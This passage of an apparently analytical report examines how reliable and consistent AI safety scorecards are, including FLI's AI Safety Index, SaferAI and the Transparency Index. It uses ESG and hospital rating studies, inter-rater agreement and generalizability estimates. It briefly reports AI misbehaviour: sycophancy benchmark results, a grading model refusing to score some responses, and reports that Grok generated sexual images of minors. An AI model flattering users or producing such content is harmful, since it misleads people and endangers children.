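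Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to rating only explicit commitments in safety frameworks. Meta's framework sets out how a disaster could unfold, for example through an automated attack that takes over a well-protected corporate network. It scored 41% on this kind of risk modelling, the highest of the twelve companies. Meta also gives more detail about monitoring its models after release, whereas Google DeepMind's framework relies more on discretionary phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Other scorecards also count work such as safety research and model cards, which favours Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the different assessments "complement rather than contradict each other".

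That explanation seems incomplete, because it implies that other graders who looked only at safety frameworks would also put Meta level with Google DeepMind or ahead of it, and one panel did not. The Future of Life Institute says the Safety Frameworks domain in the December edition of its AI Safety Index uses SaferAI's indicators but is scored by the institute's own panel. The panel gave Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, and Meta and xAI a D+. Even allowing for rounding, Google DeepMind scored at least 0.6 grade points higher than Meta.

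Weights can't fully explain the difference either. SaferAI scored Google DeepMind below OpenAI in all four dimensions, so no weighting could make the two companies tie, but the panel gave them the same letter grade.

The remaining difference is in how the graders read the same frameworks. The institute wrote in its summary that Meta's framework was relatively comprehensive but set its trigger for safety measures too high. A panel of experts can mark a company down for that, but SaferAI's method doesn't judge how good a threshold is. The panel may also have given less weight to discretionary wording than SaferAI's raters did. So the two scorecards contradict each other on this pair of companies, at least about how good Meta's framework is.

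### Shared material makes the agreement look stronger

The 1.5% chance calculated above holds only if the scorecards are independent, and they aren't. The Future of Life Institute borrows SaferAI's criteria for its Safety Frameworks domain and AI Lab Watch's list of research for its Existential Safety domain. It also includes SaferAI's analysis in its grading sheets, so panel members could see how SaferAI had judged a company before they graded it.

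Removing the two domains affected by this borrowing, Safety Frameworks and Existential Safety, does not change the order of the companies in the December ranking. The average of the four remaining letter grades is 2.93 for Anthropic, 2.50 for OpenAI, 2.00 for Google DeepMind, and 1.00 for both xAI and Meta, which also tie on letter grades when all six domains are included. The borrowed domains therefore did not create the agreement with SaferAI. Google DeepMind's C+ also shows that the panel didn't simply copy SaferAI's conclusions.

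The scorecards also share sources and some criteria, which is less visible but probably more important. All five depend heavily on the same public documents, such as model cards and safety frameworks. The AI Safety Index and the Transparency Index both reward a company for publishing its system prompt (the standing instructions it gives its model), running a bug bounty programme, explaining how it protects whistleblowers, and having outsiders test a model before release. A company that starts publishing its system prompt can therefore rise on both at once. Because of this overlap, agreement between the scorecards is not independent confirmation.

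A small calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose two scorecards each have a correlation of v with companies' actual safety practice, and their errors have a correlation of e with each other. The correlation between the scorecards is then

r = v² + e(1 − v²)

If the errors are independent, e is 0, and an r of 0.73 implies a v of about 0.85, which would make both scorecards very good. But if e is 0.64, the same r implies a v of only 0.5. A reader can't tell from the agreement between scorecards which of these is closer to the truth without knowing how much the scorecards' mistakes share a common cause, such as one company writing better documents than another.

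### What ratings of ordinary companies show

Investors have faced a similar problem for longer with ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six leading providers' ratings of 924 companies. The correlations between pairs of providers ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. Credit ratings, which estimate how likely a company is to default on its debts, have a correlation of about 0.99 between different agencies.

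Berg and colleagues computed ordinary correlations between scores, not ranks. For the five AI companies, the same kind of correlation is 0.83 between the AI Safety Index and SaferAI, 0.81 between the AI Safety Index and the Transparency Index, and 0.68 between SaferAI and the Transparency Index. The average is 0.77, well above the figure for ESG ratings. But five companies are a very small sample, and they include some obvious leaders and laggards, which raises a correlation. The Future of Life Institute also openly borrows from other raters' published analyses, and Berg and colleagues don't report ESG raters doing this.

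Their main contribution was to divide the disagreement into three sources:

- Scope: one rater counts something that another leaves out, such as lobbying.
- Measurement: raters judge the same thing by different evidence. One might judge a company's treatment of its workers by staff turnover and another by the number of court cases over labour practices.
- Weights: raters agree on what to count but not on how much it matters.

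To do this, Berg and colleagues first sorted the raters' 709 indicators into 64 categories, creating a category whenever at least two raters had indicators on the same subject. They averaged each rater's indicators within a category to get category scores, then used regression to estimate the weights that would best reproduce each rater's published totals from those scores. The accuracy was 79% to 99%, so a simple weighted average describes the ratings closely even though the raters use more complicated formulas. Finally, they split the differences between the reconstructed ratings into the three sources.

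An example with one company and two invented raters, A and B, shows the arithmetic of the last step. Both rate testing and governance, and A also rates disclosure.

| | A's weight | A's score | B's weight | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | 0.4 | 50 | 0.7 | 30 |
| Governance | 0.4 | 60 | 0.3 | 60 |
| Disclosure | 0.2 | 90 | none | none |
| Total | | 62 | | 39 |

The gap is 23 points. Scope accounts for 0.2 × 90 = 18 of them, because B gives no points for disclosure. We can isolate measurement by applying the averages of the raters' weights, 0.55 for testing and 0.35 for governance, to both raters' scores for the categories they share. Measurement then accounts for 0.55 × (50 − 30) = 11 points. Weights account for the rest, 23 − 18 − 11 = −6 points, which means that the raters' different weights narrowed the gap.

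Across the real ESG ratings, measurement contributed 56% of the disagreement, scope 38% and weights 6%. Two raters who adopted identical weights would therefore still disagree almost as much as before. This weakens the view that arguments over ratings are mostly arguments over values, since a rater's values show most plainly in its weights, although the choice of what to count also involves values.

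The split between scope and measurement depends on how broad the categories are. Berg and colleagues point out that if they had matched only identical indicators, the raters would have had nothing in common and all the disagreement would have counted as scope. With broader categories, some of it counts as measurement instead. To check that their own judgement hadn't produced the result, they repeated the analysis with the Sustainability Accounting Standards Board's categories, and the findings were consistent. Using 2017 data instead of 2014 data gave very similar results.

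Raters agreed on total scores at least as well as on the parts. The average correlation between raters was 0.54 for the totals, compared with 0.53 for environmental scores, 0.42 for social scores and 0.30 for governance scores. Errors in different parts can cancel out in a total, so two raters may agree about a company overall while disagreeing about its strengths and weaknesses.

### What divides the AI scorecards

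The full ESG analysis won't work for AI companies, because five companies are too few to estimate even a handful of weights. We can still examine each pair of companies that the scorecards order differently, and the main cause of the disagreement is different for each pair.

For OpenAI and Google the cause is mostly scope. Google is ahead on the Transparency Index, but OpenAI is ahead on the AI Safety Index and with SaferAI. The Transparency Index has three groups of indicators that are close to what a safety scorecard would cover: risks, measures to reduce those risks, and monitoring after release. On these 17 indicators alone, the points calculated from the percentages that Wan and colleagues published are:

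| Company | Risks (5) | Mitigations (5) | Monitoring (7) | Total (17) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3 | 4 | 5 | 12 |
| Anthropic | 3 | 4 | 4 | 11 |
| Google | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Meta | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| xAI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

OpenAI is now far ahead of Google, and the first four companies are in the same order as in the White House study. The full index puts Google ahead because it also counts things that have little to do with safety.

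The scorecards disagree about Google and Meta mostly because of measurement, as the panel's grades for safety frameworks show. Weights also matter a little, because SaferAI's own scores would put Google DeepMind ahead of Meta if it gave somewhat more weight to treating risks.

Of the three scorecards, only the AI Safety Index ranks xAI above Meta, and it does so because of xAI's C for Information Sharing. Yet xAI tied for last on the Transparency Index, and Stanford HAI reported that it shared no information about its training data, its model's risks or its efforts to reduce them. Both scorecards rate openness, but they use different evidence. The Information Sharing grade partly depends on whether a company returned the institute's survey, which xAI did and Meta did not, and whether it signed voluntary agreements. xAI had partly signed the EU's code of practice, and Meta had not signed it.

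In July 2025, AI Lab Watch's scores for sharing information about risks were 35% for Anthropic, 32% for OpenAI, 28% for xAI, 13% for Google DeepMind and 0% for Meta. That is almost exactly the order of the institute's Information Sharing grades, but the scores' correlation with the full Transparency Index is only 0.50. Part of the reason is that Stein-Perlman wants companies to share information on incidents, risks and capabilities, but not some of their research on making models more capable. The Transparency Index awards points for a detailed description of a model's architecture and for the code to train it, and those disclosures might worry him.

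Differences in scope are probably a larger source of disagreement among AI scorecards than among ESG ratings. The ESG raters all try to cover the same three broad areas. In contrast, SaferAI rates only one of the AI Safety Index's six domains, and about a third of the Transparency Index concerns data, computing power and other resources that safety scorecards mostly don't cover. Readers can allow for differences in scope by checking what each scorecard covers. Differences in measurement are harder to allow for, because two scorecards can use the same heading, such as safety frameworks, and still reach different conclusions about the same company.

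As with the ESG ratings, weights seem to matter least. They affect the order only when two companies nearly tie, as Meta and xAI did in December.

Berg and colleagues also found a "rater effect", in which a company that did well in one of a rater's categories tended to do well in that rater's other categories too. This explained 15% of the variation in category scores after allowing for the company and the category. One possible cause is that an analyst's overall impression of a company influences the score they give it in each category.

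The same could happen with AI companies. In December the institute's panel gave Anthropic the best or joint-best grade in every domain. SaferAI rated OpenAI above Anthropic on identifying and analysing risks, and Stein-Perlman rated Google DeepMind above Anthropic on planning. These differences could reflect a rater effect, or Anthropic may be good at most things and the graders may have noticed different details. Telling these explanations apart would take several graders' scores for the same companies and domains.

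### Four ratings of American hospitals

Hospital ratings are a tougher comparison because they cover far more organisations. J. Matthew Austin and colleagues (2015) compared four national systems in the United States, run by U.S. News & World Report, Healthgrades, the Leapfrog Group and Consumer Reports. No hospital was a high performer in all four. Of the 844 hospitals that were high performers in at least one system, only 10% were high performers in any other. Austin and colleagues thought this was probably because each system had its own methods, focus and measures. For example, U.S. News concentrated on difficult cases in particular specialties, and Leapfrog on keeping patients safe from errors and infections.

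A similar test is possible for AI. The top three companies on each of the five scorecards are:

| Scorecard | Top three |
|---|---|
| AI Safety Index, December 2025 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
| SaferAI | Anthropic, OpenAI, G42 |
| Transparency Index | IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs |
| AI Lab Watch | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI |
| White House study | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google |

No company is in the top three on every scorecard. Seven companies make at least one top three, and three of those seven (43%) make more than one. That is much higher than the hospitals' 10%, but each AI scorecard covers only seven to 16 companies, so even top threes chosen at random would often overlap. The Transparency Index's top three, though, had little chance to appear in the others. IBM is also in the White House study, but no other scorecard here rates Writer or AI21 Labs.

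The hospital study suggests what could happen if AI scorecards covered hundreds of developers instead of a dozen. The large gap between Anthropic and xAI would remain, but many more developers would have similar scores, and different scorecards could rank them differently.

ESG raters often disagree, but Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose making them all use the same method. They argue that a standard would "set in stone an imperfect measure", which companies could learn to manipulate, and would remove the incentive to develop better ones. They also think existing ratings contain useful information despite the noise, especially about the relationship between ESG performance and stock returns.

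The same argument applies to AI. If every scorecard used SaferAI's 65 criteria, the rankings would probably agree more closely, but the institute's panel might not have had the chance to object that Meta's threshold was too high.

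## Would other graders or other tests have given the same result?

Two panels of experts could read the same file on a company and grade it differently. Part of any ranking would then depend on which experts the organisation invited.

Most of the scorecards provide little evidence about whether other graders would have given the same result. The Future of Life Institute publishes only the average of its reviewers' grades, so a C could mean that everyone gave a C or that half the panel gave an A and the other half an F. Stein-Perlman graded alone for AI Lab Watch, so there are no other grades to compare with his. SaferAI's reviewers revised their colleagues' scores instead of grading independently, so they produced no agreement figure. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable evaluators might disagree about whether a passage deserves 25% or 50%. All six authors worked at SaferAI,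 which had helped write G42's framework, so nobody outside that organisation reviewed G42's third-place score.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* used pairs of scorers, who wrote more specific criteria as they found disagreements. This probably made the final scores more consistent, but it doesn't show how often two new scorers using the finished criteria would agree.

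### What 85% agreement is worth

The clearest evidence comes from the first edition of the Transparency Index, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023). Two researchers independently scored ten companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, noting a source and a reason for each score. They agreed on 85.2% of the 1,000 scores.

That percentage is flattering, because two people who guessed would also agree fairly often. A statistic called Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

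κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. If each researcher had awarded 34% of the points at random, both would say yes 11.6% of the time (0.34 × 0.34) and both would say no 43.6% of the time (0.66 × 0.66), so they would agree on about 55% of the indicators. They actually agreed on about 85%, which is 30 percentage points above chance out of a possible 45, so κ is 30/45, or 0.67, the published figure. The 34% is worked backwards from that figure, but it is close to the companies' average final score of 37. Chance agreement gives a κ of 0 and perfect agreement a κ of 1. By a common convention, 0.67 counts as "substantial".

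Raw agreement can overstate how reliable graders are when they would often agree by chance. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026), two people checked the same 100 answers by language models and agreed on 84.0% of them, but κ was only 0.38. These figures imply chance agreement of about 74%, which was high because the raters accepted most of the answers. The same could happen on the AI Safety Index. In July, six of the nine companies got an F in Existential Safety. Reviewers might agree almost perfectly about those Fs without being able to tell the six companies apart.

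The two Transparency Index researchers disagreed on about 15 indicators per company. If each disagreement was equally likely to go either way, their totals for the same company would typically differ by about 4 points, the square root of 15. The final scores ran from 12 for Amazon to 54 for Meta, so a difference of that size could swap companies with close scores but would not change the broad order. The published totals should vary less than this, because the researchers discussed every disagreement before settling on a score.

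Their disagreements usually arose because one of them had overlooked a document or because they had interpreted an indicator's detailed wording differently. Comparing reviewers' scores on the AI Safety Index couldn't reveal an overlooked document, because the institute's staff gather the evidence and give all the reviewers the same file. If the staff miss a document, the reviewers could agree completely and all be wrong.

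The 2023 team also let the companies contest their scores. Eight of the ten did, contesting an average of 8.75 scores each and gaining an average of 1.25 points. They could cite only information that was public on September 15, 2023, so this was a fair test of the grading, and the scores changed little. The rise of almost ten points after companies responded in 2025 is harder to interpret as a test of the grading, because Wan and colleagues also invited companies to clarify their practices and improve their disclosures.

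### How much could the panel's grades vary?

Without the individual grades, an outsider can estimate the error in the AI Safety Index only by assuming how much reviewers differ. Assume that four reviewers grade each domain, and that their grades for a company scatter around the average with a standard deviation of one full grade, the distance from a C to a B. Assume also that their errors are independent. The error in an average then shrinks with the square root of the number of grades in it:

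- For one domain, the error is 1/√4 = 0.50.
- For the average of six domains, it is 0.50/√6 = 0.20.
- For the difference between two companies' averages, it is 0.20 × √2 = 0.29.

In the Winter 2025 edition, Anthropic led OpenAI by 0.36, a little more than one such error. If that were the true gap, a new panel would put OpenAI ahead about one time in ten. The five companies from fourth to eighth place were within 0.19 of one another, well inside the error. Even xAI and Alibaba Cloud, at the two ends of that group, would change places about one time in four, and closer pairs would do so more often. Under these assumptions, the order of the five carries very little information.

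By a common rule of thumb, a gap is firm if it is at least twice the error, which here means at least 0.58. In the July 2026 table, the only neighbours that far apart are Google DeepMind and Meta, at 0.69. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI had grown, but only to 0.38.

The result depends on the assumptions, of course. The table shows some alternatives.

| Standard deviation of reviewers' grades | Reviewers per domain | Error in a company's total | Error in the difference between two companies |
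|---|---|---|---|
| One grade | 3 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| One grade | 4 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| One grade | 7 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| One grade | 20 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Half a grade | 4 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

A standard deviation of a full grade is probably too high for the developers at the bottom of the table. Mistral's total of 0.33 must come mostly from Fs, with an occasional better grade. If a third of its grades were Ds and the rest Fs, the standard deviation would be about half a grade. The error in the difference between two totals would then be 0.14, exactly the gap between DeepSeek and Mistral.

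Each reviewer grades all the companies in a domain, so one who marks everybody half a grade too low lowers every company's average equally and doesn't change the differences between them. If half the variance in the reviewers' grades came from this kind of strictness, the error in a difference would fall from 0.29 to 0.20. A whole panel that is too harsh about existential safety also leaves the differences unchanged. The only exception is at the bottom of the scale, because a strict reviewer can't give anything lower than an F. Strictness therefore lowers Anthropic's average more than Mistral's and makes the gap between them look smaller.

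In *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing language models for dangerous capabilities, three experts in chemical and biological safety independently scored 50 transcripts of models' behaviour and 50 possibly harmful responses. Their intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from the items rather than the graders, was 0.91 for the transcripts and 0.85 for the responses. However, one expert was consistently stricter and never used the top of the scale for the responses. Such strictness hardly matters for deciding which response is worse, but it matters much more for verdicts with fixed cut-offs, such as letter grades, which have a cut-off at every step.

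If a reviewer is biased for or against a company in every domain, averaging the six domains doesn't remove that error. In the extreme case, where the same four reviewers grade everything and disagree only because of such biases, the error in a company's total stays at 0.50 and the error in the difference between two totals is 0.71. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI would be about half of that second error. The actual errors are presumably smaller, because reviewers grade only the domains in their own field, but the "rater effect" that Berg and colleagues found in ESG ratings makes some carry-over between domains likely.

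The institute could replace these assumptions with facts by publishing the standard deviation of the grades in each domain and how much of it came from differences in reviewers' strictness. It could still keep the individual grades private.

A similar estimate for SaferAI assumes instead that a second rater would differ by one 25-point step, in a random direction, on a third of the 65 criteria. With equal weights, a company's total would move by about 1.8 points and the difference between two companies by about 2.5. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI and Meta's lead over Google DeepMind are both 1 point, within that error. G42's 3-point lead over Meta is only just outside it.

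### Who has graded safety documents independently?

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) sets out seven criteria, each graded from A to F, and proposes several ways to apply them. One is to survey independent experts, ideally more than 20, and publish the variance and their reasons beside the average grade. If the AI Safety Index had 20 reviewers per domain, the error in the difference between two companies' scores would be 0.13. Anthropic's lead would then be clear, but the order from fourth to eighth would not. It would be difficult to find 20 people with the expertise and the time.

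They also suggest a Delphi study, in which experts fill in the survey, see anonymised summaries of each other's reasons, discuss them at a workshop and then revise their grades. This should catch misreadings that a survey would leave in the average, but it takes longer, and participants may drift towards the most prominent expert's view instead of the best argument. SaferAI's procedure resembles a Delphi study without the independent first round. Their last suggestion is an audit, which gives graders confidential information and access to key staff. An audit could change the grades more than any number of extra reviewers, since reviewers reading the same public documents all lack the same information.

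Alaga and colleagues expected inconsistent scores because many of their criteria are hard to measure objectively and they thought graders might struggle to tell the six grades apart. For example, a framework earns a D if the effort behind it is "not commensurate with the stakes", an E if it is "clearly not commensurate" and an F if it is "far from commensurate". They published the rubric without grading any real frameworks, so their work does not measure how large the inconsistency is.

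The nearest thing to a test comes from Japan's AI Safety Institute. In *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani, 2026), three AI safety researchers compared the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda with two White House documents. They rated the similarity of each pair on 15 topics, such as security and incident reporting, from 0 (mostly different) to 5 (almost identical). The standard deviation of their scores was generally within 1. One point on that scale equals about 0.9 grade points on the AI Safety Index, so a full grade looks like a plausible upper limit for the standard deviation of the panel's grades.

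The comparison is limited because similarity is easier to judge than quality. The researchers also saw lists of activities that ChatGPT had extracted from the documents, along with machine-written summaries and comparisons. Shared material like this, or like the institute's grading sheets, tends to make graders agree, even on points the material gets wrong.

Semitsu and colleagues also had five language models do the scoring. The models' scores differed from the people's by between 1 and 2 points on average, and the results varied considerably between models given the same instructions. The researchers recommend combining several models. Tests on a different task, judging whether a model's response is safe, have given mixed results. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026), which gathers evidence for the EU's code of practice, two language models agreed with human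 raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other, although one of the models refused to score 12 of the responses. But in *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), models matched human raters only 62% to 71% of the time overall, and less than 60% on responses about self-harm. A language model could give a company's safety framework a cheap second reading, but on this evidence it would be a poor substitute for a second expert.

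### A different test can put a different model first

Reviewers of the Current Harms domain also rely on scores from four sets of safety benchmarks. No panel produces these scores, but they still depend on someone's choice of questions, format and marking method, and other choices could have produced different scores.

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six leading models on four safety benchmarks covering social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and whether a model refuses the right requests. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds, which are software that wraps a model in extra steps, such as a second call that criticises the first answer. This produced 60,112 scored evaluations.

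Two of the scaffolds changed the overall safety rate by less than one percentage point. The third, which splits a question into parts and combines the answers, lowered it by 7.3 points. Part of this drop occurred because most of the benchmarks are multiple-choice, and splitting up a question usually removed the options. When Gringras put the options back, four of the five models tested recovered between 40% and 91% of the drop.

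This led to a separate experiment with 4,400 evaluations, in which five models answered the same questions both as multiple choice and in their own words. The safety scores were higher when models used their own words, by 4.8 points for bias, 5.7 for truthfulness and 19.6 for sycophancy. On a test of general knowledge they were 9.2 points lower, so the open format isn't simply easier. The sycophancy results changed the order of the models:

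| Model | Non-sycophantic answers, multiple choice | Non-sycophantic answers, own words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.1% | 75.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32.1% | 48.6% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.1% | 53.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.0% | 29.3% |

GPT-5.2 scores 15 points higher than Opus in one format and 15 points lower in the other. The rank correlation between the two formats is still 0.80.

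Some of the shift between formats may come from the marking, because a program read off the multiple-choice answers while a language model judged the open ones. In a check on the main study, a second model's scores matched the original ones with a κ of 0.95 for truthfulness and 0.93 for bias, where the right answer is on a list. For refusals, where a language model had judged the original answers, as it had the open ones, κ was only 0.49. Gringras also used Opus to build much of the software for the study, and says that an independent team should repeat it with software built by another model.

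### What a generalizability coefficient of 0.25 means

A scorecard that averages benchmark results needs the average to hold for more than the particular benchmarks it happened to use. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed for measurements of human behaviour, estimates whether it would. It splits the variation in scores into parts and asks how much reflects lasting differences between the things being measured, in this case models:

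G = (variance between models) / (variance between models + error variance)

Error here means any change in a model's position that would come from picking other benchmarks and scaffolds of the same general kind. A G of 1 would mean that the choice makes no difference, and a G of 0 would mean that the average ranks models no better than chance. Gringras calculated a G of 0.251 for the average over four benchmarks and four scaffolds.

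The variance between models was about 0.00069, or a standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points. With G at 0.251, the error variance must be about three times as large, or a standard deviation of 4.5 points. So the models' lasting differences are smaller than the error in measuring them. If two teams each picked their own four benchmarks and four scaffolds, their average scores for the same models should correlate at only about 0.25.

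A hard benchmark, like a strict reviewer, lowers every model's score but preserves the differences between models. Gringras's most prominent comparison, that the choice of benchmark explains 15.1% of the variation in outcomes and the choice of scaffold only 0.5%, mostly reflects this harmless effect. Two smaller figures matter more for rankings. The choice of model explained 1.5% of the variation, while the tendency of particular models to do well or badly on particular benchmarks explained 1.9%. That tendency doesn't cancel out when models are compared, and it is the main reason G is low. Adding benchmarks would raise G slowly. Gringras projects a G of 0.51 for 12 benchmarks and eight scaffolds.

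The estimate is very uncertain because it comes from only five models. Its 95% interval runs from 0 (useless) to 0.879 (very good). Gringras left out a sixth model, Gemini 3 Pro, because it had no usable sycophancy results. The estimate is 0.37 with all six models and a method that tolerates missing data, 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark, and 0 with the data before exclusions. Gringras concludes that a single safety number shouldn't decide whether a company releases a model. That is sensible, but five models are too few to tell whether such numbers are reliable.

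There are also two reasons to expect a higher G for a scorecard like the AI Safety Index. First, G depends on how much the models differ, and Gringras chose six leading ones. A group that included clearly weaker models would vary more and have a higher G, even if the tests were no better. Second, G treats the benchmarks as a sample from a larger pool. If an index maker instead defines safety as performance on bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and refusals alone, a model's particular strength on one of them counts toward its score instead of as error. G would then be much higher, but only for people who accept that definition.

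The benchmarks are also only four of the nine indicators in one of the index's six domains, which limits the effect that a poor choice of benchmarks could have on the total. If other benchmarks had led the panel to give xAI a D- in Current Harms instead of an F, and Alibaba Cloud a D instead of a C-, xAI's total would have risen by about 0.12 and Alibaba Cloud's would have fallen by about the same amount. That would have put xAI narrowly ahead, 0.77 to 0.75, but neither change alone would have been enough.

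## Do changes between editions show changes in the companies?

The Future of Life Institute has published four editions of its AI Safety Index in 19 months, beginning with *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024). The institute says it keeps the indicators largely stable so that readers can see how each company's practices change. The table shows the overall scores and some of the other things that changed along with them.

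| | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | | | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
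| Mistral | | | | 0.33 |
| Indicators | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| Reviewers (new ones) | 7 | 6 (1) | 8 (2) | 7 (1) |
| Companies that answered the survey | xAI, Zhipu AI | OpenAI, xAI, Zhipu AI | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, Z.ai | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Z.ai |

Only four people have served on every panel: Stuart Russell, David Krueger, Sneha Revanur and Tegan Maharaj. The survey shrank from 85 questions in the first edition to 34 in the second. In the first edition Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta responded only by pointing to material they had already published, and OpenAI declined to take part.

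Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have taken the top three places in every edition. The order below them is much less stable, as the rank correlations between consecutive editions show.

| Editions compared | Companies in both | Rank correlation | Rank correlation below the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 and July 2025 | 6 | 0.77 | −0.50 (3 companies) |
| July and December 2025 | 7 | 0.96 | 0.80 (4 companies) |
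| December 2025 and July 2026 | 8 | 0.79 | 0.10 (5 companies) |

Three companies are too few for the −0.50 to be informative. The 0.10 is close to the average for two random orders, roughly as we'd expect if the December order of those five closely matched companies was mostly noise.

Scores can also change a lot while the rank correlation stays high. Between July and December 2025 only Meta and Z.ai swapped places, but DeepSeek's score nearly tripled, from 0.37 to 1.02. Seven months later it had fallen to 0.47. If both changes reflected DeepSeek's conduct, the company became much safer in late 2025 and then lost nearly all of that improvement. The Future of Life Institute gave modest reasons for the rise: DeepSeek's employees had become more outspoken about the risks of advanced AI, and the company had helped to set standards.

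### A grade can change when a score barely does

The July 2026 scorecard has a downward arrow beside OpenAI, whose grade went from C+ to C. Its score fell by 0.03, from 2.31 to 2.28, and a C+ starts at 2.3. Google DeepMind's score fell by 0.07 and Alibaba Cloud's by 0.11, but they got no arrows because they didn't cross a grade boundary. However, OpenAI's grade is still C+ in the text of the same report.

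If four reviewers graded each domain, just two or three of them marking OpenAI one step lower in a single domain would produce the 0.03 difference.

The first edition printed domain scores to two decimals beside the letter grades, which confirms that the institute rounds down. Anthropic scored 2.67 for risk assessment and received a C+, although a B- is worth 2.7. A company just below a boundary therefore looks a full step worse than one just above it.

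Of the eight companies graded in both of the latest editions, five got a different letter grade in the second. Some grades would change even if no company did. If the error in a company's total is 0.20, the rough estimate above, an unchanged company would get a different letter slightly more than half the time when a new panel grades each edition. With half that error, it would happen about a third of the time. The true rate is probably lower, since six of the seven reviewers in July 2026 had also graded in December.

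### Why did Meta rise and xAI fall?

The institute summarized the July results as "Meta improves and xAI deteriorates", and Axios reported that Meta moved from sixth to fourth and xAI from fourth to seventh. But Meta would have come fourth even with its December score of 1.10, because every company that had been just ahead of or just behind it fell below 0.9.

The grades in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) let readers trace the changes by domain. The last column shows the average change for the three other companies that were close to Meta and xAI in December.

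| Domain | xAI | Meta | Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | D to D- (−0.3) | D to D+ (+0.3) | −1.1 |
| Current Harms | F to F (0) | D+ to D- (−0.6) | +0.2 |
| Safety Frameworks | D+ to D (−0.3) | D+ to C- (+0.4) | +0.2 |
| Existential Safety | F to F (0) | F to F (0) | 0 |
| Governance | D to F (−1.0) | D to D+ (+0.3) | −0.9 |
| Information Sharing | C to D (−1.0) | D- to D+ (+0.6) | −0.7 |
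| Average of the letters | −0.43 | +0.17 | −0.37 |
| Published total | −0.52 | +0.22 | −0.30 |

xAI lost a full grade point in both Governance and Information Sharing, but the three similar companies lost nearly as much there and far more in Risk Assessment. More than half of xAI's fall was therefore shared with its neighbours. Meta is the exception, because it gained while the others lost.

The two new indicators, on safety incidents and military work, are both in the Current Harms domain. xAI already had an F there, so the reports that Grok had generated sexual images of minors couldn't lower its letter grade. They could have lowered the score behind the F, but by less than 0.7, which would take less than 0.12 off xAI's total. Meta's grade in the domain fell, and reviewers cited a $375 million jury finding over children's safety. The new indicators therefore probably hurt Meta, the company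 that rose between editions.

The other five domains kept the same 28 indicators. Averaging the letter grades in those domains alone gives a fairer comparison between the two editions:

| Company | December 2025 | Rank | July 2026 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 1.06 | 4 | 0.54 | 5 |
| Z.ai | 0.94 | 5 | 0.34 | 7 |
| Meta | 0.80 | 6 | 1.12 | 4 |
| DeepSeek | 0.74 | 7 | 0.14 | 8 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.72 | 8 | 0.48 | 6 |

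On these indicators Meta still rises to fourth, but xAI drops only one place. It came seventh in the full index because reviewers raised Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud in Current Harms, where xAI stayed at the bottom. (xAI's lead over Alibaba Cloud in this table is only 0.06, which rounding could erase.)

In July 2026, Meta answered the institute's survey for the first time and xAI stopped answering it. In the first edition, not answering lowered a company's grade by one step in one domain, which lowered its total by about 0.05 to 0.07. Since then the survey has been an ordinary indicator, with no fixed penalty for not answering. It can also affect other domains. For example, 16 of its 35 questions are about whistleblowing, as are three of the four indicators in Governance.

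At most, the survey caused all of xAI's losses in Governance and Information Sharing. Restoring those points would raise xAI's total by 0.33, to 0.98, and put it fifth. Removing Meta's gains in the same two domains would leave Meta with 1.17, still fourth. The survey could explain the last two places xAI fell, but not why Meta passed it. Even this limit is generous, because Governance grades fell as far for Z.ai, which answered both times, and DeepSeek, which answered neither time, as they did for xAI.

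Some of the shared decline probably came from stricter grading. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, for example, seem to have received lower grades for the same gap in their records. In December, the institute advised both companies to publish basic model evaluations, and reviewers still gave each a D for Risk Assessment. In July, both got an F, and the institute explained that they offered little or nothing to assess.

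Two of December's reviewers had left by then, including Jessica Newman, an AI governance specialist. Robert Trager, another governance expert, had joined. The grading sheets also covered US state laws for the first time, which may have raised reviewers' expectations. The panel's membership matters most where companies publish little. On Governance, some reviewers found "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others gave weight to the absence of any reported retaliation against whistleblowers.

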